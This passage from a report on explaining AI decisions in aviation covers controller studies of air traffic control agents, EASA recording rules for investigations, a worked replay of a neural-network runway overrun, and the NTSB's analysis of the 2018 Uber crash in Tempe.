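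Hawk follows rules and plans no further than the next clearance. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for the aircraft's most efficient route, identifies any other aircraft in the way, then any in the way of those, and optimises all their plans together. For both agents, the display listed recent clearances and circled the "relevant" aircraft, which were those that constrained a selected aircraft's plan. Falcon's display also drew its plans as lines.

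The circles helped controllers diagnose one of Hawk's faults. Hawk had marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to come within 5 miles of each other. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups. Knowing this could help them anticipate the fault next time.

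They could not diagnose another fault, in which Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft called AKK8 when, in their view, it could have resumed its own route. A circle around a nearby aircraft can explain a turn, but it is less helpful for explaining why the agent has not ended one. Hawk also had no longer-term plan for the display to show.

Falcon's display showed complete plans, and controllers saw the benefit, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". Falcon's plans are also provisional, because each new arrival can change the plans of aircraft already in the sector. Project Bluebird could measure how often Falcon keeps to a plan it has displayed, and for how long. For Hawk, the researchers could pause the simulation and ask controllers to forecast the next clearance, which they did not do in this study.

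Controllers did not trust an agent just because they could follow it. Procter and colleagues found that controllers often judged the agents' work to be below the standard of good controlling, and that their opinion of the agents fell further each time they saw the same failure to plan early.

### What an assessor can follow

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* covers Project Bluebird's digital twin. The last of its eleven main claims is about explaining plans, and calls for explanations that suit the assessor's expertise and the pace of a real-time exercise. Because the radar picture changes every six seconds, the framework favours circling relevant aircraft and drawing plans in a distinctive colour. It also suggests counterfactual explanations, such as "the agent would not have turned aircraft A if aircraft B had been 1,000 feet higher". The framework sets out the evidence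 the project will need, and does not claim that any agent has passed.

Experts would check the circles by judging whether they would have picked the same aircraft. As with plans, their approval would not show that the explanation is faithful. Hawk's circle around TomJet was apparently faithful, and the controllers objected to it. If the display had hidden TomJet, they might have approved a false explanation. Engineers could run a better test with a digital twin. They could delete a circled aircraft, rerun the situation and see whether the clearance changes, then repeat this with uncircled aircraft.

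### When controllers want a reason

Researchers have often assumed that controllers want explanations. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries about this, in sessions of two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detected a conflict and advised turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of the other. They then considered eleven goals that an explanation might serve. The table gives their answers for nine.

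| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learn from the advice | 6 |
| Find out why two similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 |
| Settle a disagreement with the system | 4 |
| Improve on the advice | 4 |
| Balance several objectives | 4 |
| Decide whether to trust a new system | 1, and 2 more on request |
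| Follow advice they already agreed with | 0, and 1 on request |

Controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations for the other two goals: checking that advice was safe and detecting bias, such as the system always giving priority to the higher aircraft.

The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Ensuring safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, followed by judging whether to trust the system (3.25) and balancing objectives (3.5). Writing reports (9.25) and communicating with supervisors (9.5) came last. The differences across all eleven goals were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), and the findings are tentative because they come from only eight people imagining a tool. The controllers came closest to unanimity in wanting explanations for the two tasks they ranked lowest, which they regarded as administrative work with little effect on live traffic.

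For live traffic, several controllers wanted explanations on demand, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the other aircraft involved. One wanted any explanation to appear at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Another said real-time work has "no room for creativity" because it makes the work unpredictable for the rest of the team, and preferred solutions that colleagues would accept without justification.

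Earlier prototypes had disappointing results. Fennedy and colleagues describe ARTIMATION, a European project that showed controllers a proposed solution alone, with a heat map of good and bad alternatives, or with a storyboard of how the situation would develop. Controllers preferred the solution alone. Another part of the project used charts to show which factors had contributed to a predicted take-off delay, but controllers complained that the factors had little operational relevance.

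### Advice that matches the controller's habits

If controllers rarely need a reason for advice they agree with, designers could try to build tools that give advice controllers agree with. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn use the term "strategic conformance" for the degree to which a tool's way of solving problems matches its user's. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment on strategic conformance with 16 professional controllers, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the details.

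The controllers, from Shannon in Ireland, first resolved conflicts by hand. The same conflicts returned several times, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed to disguise them. About three weeks later, they worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and none reported recognising their own work.

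| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standardised) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. In half of the runs the tool carried out its advice after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it, and in the other half it waited for approval. There was no detectable difference between the two conditions.

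TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested 14 Swedish controllers in 2015, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. One plausible cause was that controllers were inconsistent. They tended to stick to a general strategy, such as turning one aircraft behind the other, but varied which aircraft they turned and in which direction. They also differed from one another, so a manoeuvre that is routine for one controller may look odd to another.

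The benefit of conformance was smaller in this follow-up. Nine trainees accepted 78% of advice based on their own solutions and 67% of other advice, but the difference was not significant. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions whatever the source, and some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. The trainees also tried a richer display of the safe headings and speeds. They said the display made the reasons for the advice much easier to understand, but they did not accept more advice when using it.

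### Conformance against explanation in MAHALO

The European project MAHALO tested conformance and explanation together. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses a grid to classify advice by these two properties. Advice that matches the controller's choice and comes with an explanation is "Perfect AI", while advice that does neither is "Stupid AI". The grid describes matching advice as "doing the right thing", which is accurate only if the controller's choice is right.

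In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report an experiment that recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and used data from 32. Advice came from a personal model of each controller, a group model trained on many controllers' solutions, or an optimiser that ignored their preferences. The display showed the advised heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written reason. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice source and display in two conflicts.

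The results for conformance were inconsistent.

| Conflict | Advice rated most like the controller's own | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimiser | Optimiser |
| Italy, B | No clear difference | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimiser | Personal and optimiser |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Personal and group |

Response times differed significantly in only one of the four cases, where Swedish controllers answered personal advice faster than group advice.

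The personal models probably did not match individual controllers closely enough. The researchers had too little data to train them, so they worked out each controller's preferences from six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. In the first Italian case, controllers thought the optimiser's advice was closer to their own solutions than the advice meant to copy them. In the three cases with a clear result, they agreed most with the advice that felt most familiar. That fits the earlier experiment, although they rated agreement and familiarity moments apart, and one rating may have influenced the other.

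Explanations had no overall effect, though the data leaned towards a negative one, probably because the display showed how far apart the tool intended to keep the two aircraft. In the second Italian conflict, the optimiser aimed for 7.7 nautical miles. With the fullest display, controllers who usually left about that much space typically kept the distance as it was, while those with other habits typically changed it by 2.6 miles. The explanation may have given the second group grounds to disagree. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help controllers decide whether the advice suits the situation, and that greater understanding need not bring greater acceptance. By that standard, an explanation that leads controllers to reject more advice may be working well.

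### Familiar or predictable?

Conformance could work by making advice predictable. A controller who has already noticed a conflict usually has a solution in mind, and needs little time to check advice that matches it. The one-second saving at Shannon fits this account. But controllers may simply prefer their own solutions, and none of these experiments asked them to predict the advice before it appeared.

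The Shannon experiment could not have separated the effect of predictability from that of familiarity, because the unfamiliar advice could come from any of a controller's colleagues and so followed no single style that the controller could have learned. A tool that always turned the faster aircraft behind the slower one would match few controllers' habits, but after an hour of practice they could probably predict nearly all its advice. Researchers could compare such a tool with one that copies the controller and one that mixes several people's styles. Predictability would explain most of the benefit if controllers responded to the consistent tool almost as quickly as to the copy, while familiarity would matter in its own right if they still preferred the copy.

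The distinction affects what designers should build, because copying the user has drawbacks. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that a conforming tool will sometimes reproduce human errors. It also cannot provide a second opinion. Suppose a controller chooses a poor solution in 5 out of 100 conflicts, and a separate tool does so at the same rate but independently. On average, the tool would offer a better solution in 4.75 of the controller's 5 poor cases. An exact copy would offer none, and seeing the same solution might make the controller more confident in it.

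Copying also makes the system less predictable for colleagues. Many sectors have two controllers, one who plans and one who speaks to pilots, and both hand over to others at the end of a shift. If every tool imitated its user, the incoming controller would inherit a plan in someone else's style. Westin recognises that such workplaces may have good reason to suppress individual differences. He also warns that conformance can raise trust regardless of how well a tool performs.

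In 2015 the team proposed introducing a tool with high conformance and reducing the conformance as trust grows, so that controllers gradually learn better solutions from it. This might help controllers accept the tool, but its behaviour would drift away from what they had learned to expect, much as a retrained network's would after an update. The adjustable setting that the MAHALO researchers suggest exploring would be more predictable. If controllers could choose the tool's target separation distance, they would know its goal, and a colleague taking over could read the setting.

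### Minutes away and seconds away

How much explanation a controller can use depends on the time left before a conflict. Suppose two jets are approaching head-on at 450 knots each. If one turns 30 degrees and both then fly straight, it must start turning by the time they are 19.3 nautical miles apart to keep 5 miles between them (5 / sin 15° = 19.3), which is 77 seconds before they would meet. A controller who learns of the conflict eight minutes ahead has more than six and a half minutes to study the advice, ask for a reason and consider the other traffic. One who learns of it 100 seconds ahead has 23 seconds to decide, speak and wait for the pilot to begin the turn, and spending six seconds reading an explanation would use about a quarter of that time.

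None of these experiments compared conflicts minutes away with conflicts that needed action at once. The Shannon simulation comes closest to showing what time pressure does, because it ran at four times normal speed and varied the amount of traffic. Controllers accepted 75% of advice in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice when they were busy. If so, a controller with only seconds to act would probably accept bad advice too.

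The interviews suggest that when there are minutes to spare, explanations are most useful if the advice is surprising and the controller can ask for them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that even then, absorbing an explanation takes attention away from the traffic. Displaying the plan may be a better default, because controllers can check the next few clearances against their own intentions.

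When a collision is seconds away, controllers may most need to know what advisories the pilots are receiving from other automation. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller noticed a conflict late and told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and a Boeing cargo aircraft to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The controller's display did not show the advisories. Under current international procedures, pilots follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller. Once they report it, the controller stops giving that aircraft manoeuvring instructions until the crew say the conflict is over.

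## Explanations for accident investigators

Accident investigators already know how the flight ended and need to find out why, whereas pilots need to anticipate the automation's next action. Investigators also have months to work and help from the manufacturer's engineers, so they can use explanations far too long for a cockpit display. For example, the two aircraft over Überlingen collided less than a minute after their crews' first traffic warnings, and German investigators published their report almost two years later.

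Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international standards for investigating accidents and incidents. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Under Annex 13, investigators should issue a final report within 12 months if possible, but many reports take longer. According to The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims' kin seek black box data* (2026), India's investigators said in July 2026 that they expected to have a draft final report on Air India flight 171, a conventional Boeing 787, that October, 16 months after it crashed.

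Investigators explain accidents to help prevent more of them, so an explanation is more useful if it identifies something a manufacturer can fix. "The network continued the approach because its go-around score was below the threshold" may be true, but it gives the manufacturer nothing to fix. "The training data contained almost no strong tailwinds" identifies a gap the manufacturer can fill, and other aircraft might have the same problem.

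### What EASA wants recorded

Two objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper cover recording. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after an operation, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EXP-08 adds the results of the system's own monitoring: whether its inputs were inside the operational design domain, its outputs stayed within their performance limits, and its confidence was high enough.

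Airlines would also use such recordings to check that their crews were using the system safely, and manufacturers would look in them for gradual changes, such as winds that no longer match the design assumptions. Of the three, only investigators need the recordings to be kept in crash-protected memory.

For investigations, EASA expects the recording to start automatically, no later than the system itself, and to continue until the system stops. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find any point where cooperation between the system and its user broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. The applicant should also provide ways to find the memory, recover data from it if it is damaged, and convert the data into a form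 that people can analyse.

EASA's list does not name the software version, the random seed or the controller's internal state, although an accurate reconstruction may depend on all of them. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that standards could define log formats that include the model's identity and version, its confidence and the data sources it used. A draft ISO/IEC standard on AI logging (2025) reached the enquiry stage in November 2025 and is planned for publication in June 2027.

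Recording the user is more contentious. EASA notes that investigators may need voice communications, or images of what the user did at the workstation. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that pilots' operational data must be protected from punitive and commercial use, and that others should use it only with pilots' collective consent. An Annex 13 investigation does not punish anyone, but the same images could reach an employer or a court. Regulators would need to decide who may see the images before asking crews to accept a camera.

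NPA 2025-07 keeps the general aim of supporting investigations. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to maintain traceable records for this and other purposes. Neither EASA's summary of the NPA nor its announcement of the proposed Issue 3 mentions crash-protected memory or the other recording details, so manufacturers should check the 2024 wording against the final texts.

### Replaying an overrun

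Suppose the approach network lands an airliner on a wet runway in a 14-knot tailwind, and the aircraft runs off the far end. The figures in this example are invented.

Investigators begin by recovering the recorded data and the exact software version. If the crash destroyed the flight computer, they need an identical copy from the manufacturer. They could check that copy against a recorded hash, a short digital fingerprint of the software. Frozen weights make this easy because one archived copy serves every aircraft with that version. If the network learned in service, the recorder would also have to save its weights. The approach network's 4,675 weights would take up about 19 kilobytes, but a network with 100 million weights would need about 400 megabytes for each saved version.

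Next, investigators feed the recorded inputs to the network in their original order and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. At 200 feet, the replayed and recorded go-around scores are both 0.71, below the threshold of 0.75. The match makes a computer fault at that moment unlikely. A mismatch could mean faulty hardware, the wrong software version or an incomplete recording.

The data required for a replay depends on the controller. The approach network has no memory, so investigators can check each moment separately. For a controller with memory, they need its recorded internal state or every input since its last reset, and a single missing input could change all the later outputs. If the controller makes random choices, they also need the seed, the number used to generate its random sequence. Without the seed, they might calculate that the controller had a 45% chance of going around,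 but they could not check that it drew its choice correctly. The replay must also round its results the same way the aircraft's computer did.

Once the replay matches, investigators change one input at a time to see what would have altered the decision.

| Change at 200 feet | Go-around score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Continue |
| Airspeed 2 knots higher | 0.76 | Go around |
| Height 20 feet greater at the same distance | 0.73 | Continue |
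| Tailwind 4 knots stronger | 0.71 | Continue |
| No tailwind | 0.69 | Continue |

Removing the whole tailwind barely changes the network's score, although it should change it a lot. At an airspeed of 150 knots, a 14-knot tailwind raises the speed over the ground to 164 knots. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of that speed, so the aircraft needs about 20% more runway. The weak response to the tailwind is more important than the airspeed result in the table, even though 2 more knots of airspeed would have triggered a go-around.

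Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. With four inputs, investigators can test combinations instead. Ten values of each input give 10,000 combinations, which a laptop could run through this network in less than a second. Investigators could not do the same with the millions of pixels in a camera image, so they would have to alter whole features, such as a shadow across the runway, and might create images unlike any in the network's training data.

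Investigators need a flight simulator to find out whether a different command would have prevented the accident, because the recorded inputs no longer apply once the aircraft behaves differently.

Finally, investigators need to find out why the network did not respond to the tailwind. If the operational design domain allowed tailwinds of up to 15 knots, but only 90 of the 300,000 simulated training approaches had one above 10 knots, that would be a gap in the training data. The requirements also had a gap, because the network received no information about the wet runway. Replay could not reveal this gap, since there was no runway-condition input for investigators to vary. They would find it by comparing the network's inputs with everything that a safe decision depends on.

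To find out why a network ignored strong tailwinds, investigators need the manufacturer to have kept the training data, simulator, reward function and training code, possibly for decades. They could then have engineers train ten new networks on the same data with different random seeds. If nine of them also ignored the tailwinds, the data or the reward would be the likely cause. If only one did, the original network may have been an unlucky result of its training run. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that networks trained with different seeds could score equally well in ordinary tests and still behave differently in unfamiliar conditions.

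### What fits on the recorder

The approach network's inputs and outputs are easy to store. Seven numbers of four bytes each, saved 20 times a second, come to 560 bytes per second, or about 50 megabytes over the 25 hours that a flight data recorder typically has to retain. Saving one sample a second would take less space, but the recording could miss the score briefly crossing the threshold between samples.

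Camera data take much more storage. One uncompressed high-definition camera at 30 frames per second produces about 187 megabytes per second, or roughly 17 terabytes in 25 hours. Keeping only the data from a three-minute approach would still take 34 gigabytes. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and radar can also add large amounts of data.

Compressing the recorded images would save space but change the pixels, so a replay might not reproduce the network's original output. Designers could avoid this by giving the network the same compressed image that the recorder keeps, though this might make the network slightly less accurate. They could instead record only what the network extracted from the image, such as the position of the runway's edges. Investigators could then check how the controller used that position, but not whether the network had found the right edges.

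A system on the ground can store more data than one on an aircraft and does not need crash-protected memory. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* applies EASA's recording guidance to the AI agents in the UK airspace simulation. It calls for logging throughout each simulation, with enough information to identify deviations.

### The test car in Tempe

No public accident report appears to have reconstructed a decision by a learned flight controller. The closest example is a road accident involving a learned perception system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to supervise.

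The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software version on the car. Uber gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators used the sensor output to build a timeline.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
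| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The log shows that the system detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system's design, rather than the log, explains why the changing labels were so harmful. Whenever a label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from how objects of the new type usually move. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally travel along it. The system therefore kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for people who cross away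 from a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact that called for harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. According to the NTSB's final report, the system did not alert the operator when this delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

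The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of this design's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. If it had started braking then, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because Uber's limits let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber later quadrupled that rate, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph if the maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared had stayed the same. These estimates ignore delays in the brakes, but they suggest that removing the one-second wait would have achieved little by itself.

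The NTSB's main findings came from several kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept changing its classification | System log |
| Each change of label erased her tracking history | Software design |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system drove | Software and vehicle design |
| The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, and was streaming a television show | Cabin video and phone records |
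| Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely checked the video of how they worked | Organisation |

Even a perfect explanation of the neural network would have revealed little of what the NTSB found. The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

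The *Vehicle Automation Report* does not explain why the classifier's labels kept changing, and none of the NTSB's six recommendations depended on an explanation. Four concerned how federal and state authorities assess tests of automated vehicles, one asked an association to inform the states about the crash, and one told Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. Uber had already changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, a fix that works whatever causes the change. The cause could still matter for prevention, because if the training images had contained few people pushing things, the system might also have misjudged someone with a pram.

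Recordings can also make a crash look harder to avoid than it was. In the video from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than one of the videos showed, and they concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. One minor point remained unclear from the logs. The car was already slowing for a planned right turn, and the system planned a further slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, it is unclear whether that further slowdown had started by the time the operator took the wheel.

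### Who runs the replay

After the crash, the NTSB asked Uber how its software changes would have affected the outcome. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. It reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the actual impact, when she was 88 metres away, and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Steady braking from that point at about 2.6 metres per second squared, well within the system's limits, would have stopped the car in time.

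The test of the new version is useful evidence, but that version contained several changes at once, including some unrelated to the investigation, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. Uber also ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in a good result. Investigators routinely rely on manufacturers' knowledge, and an Uber manager and a Volvo director were members of the NTSB group that examined the automation. For a learned flight controller, it would be safer for the manufacturer to supply the software and replay tools so that investigators could add or remove changes one at a time.

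Investigators may lack the staff and computers to replay a large network. In its AI compliance plan for the 2025 fiscal year, the NTSB listed computing requirements and limited specialist talent among the barriers to using AI in its own work. It also wanted tools that would preserve the integrity of investigations. Replaying a large network would need much the same skills and equipment.

Even a good analysis also prevents few accidents if nobody publishes it. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reported in November that national agencies had published too few accident reports to generate safety recommendations. If several airlines used the same neural network to fly their aircraft, an unpublished report on one airline's runway overrun could leave the others exposed to the same fault.

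### When an explanation leads to the wrong fix

A replay can show what a network did, but it is harder to establish why. In the overrun, feature attribution would show a long bar for airspeed and almost no bar for tailwind. An investigator might conclude that the wind had nothing to do with the accident, when the fault was that the wind barely affected the network's score. Even if the bars were faithful to the network's computation, they would explain why the score rose as high as 0.71, but the investigator needs to know why it didn't rise higher.

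An investigator misled by the bars might recommend that the network go around at a lower airspeed. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 would also have prevented this accident. Both changes would cause more go-arounds in calm weather, and neither would protect an aircraft that arrived at normal speed in a strong tailwind. To test the training-data explanation, engineers could add approaches with strong tailwinds to the training data, retrain the network and replay the accident. If the retrained networks went around and a control group retrained without the extra data did not, a recommendation to add such approaches would have much better support.

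Investigators' own AI tools could make them more likely to settle on a cause too early. *AI and Accident Investigation* (Clarke, 2025), a set of slides by the chief commissioner of New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, lists machine learning that finds patterns across similar accidents and predicts likely causes, and language software that drafts reports. Such predictions may be good leads for familiar kinds of accident. But the first accident caused by a learned flight controller would have few precedents, so a tool trained on past reports might predict a familiar cause such as crew error.

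The 737 MAX accidents show that an accurate account of what automation did can still lead to an inadequate remedy. In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews what to do if a faulty sensor made the stabiliser push the nose down, including switching off the electric trim. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the electric trim but could not trim the aircraft by hand.
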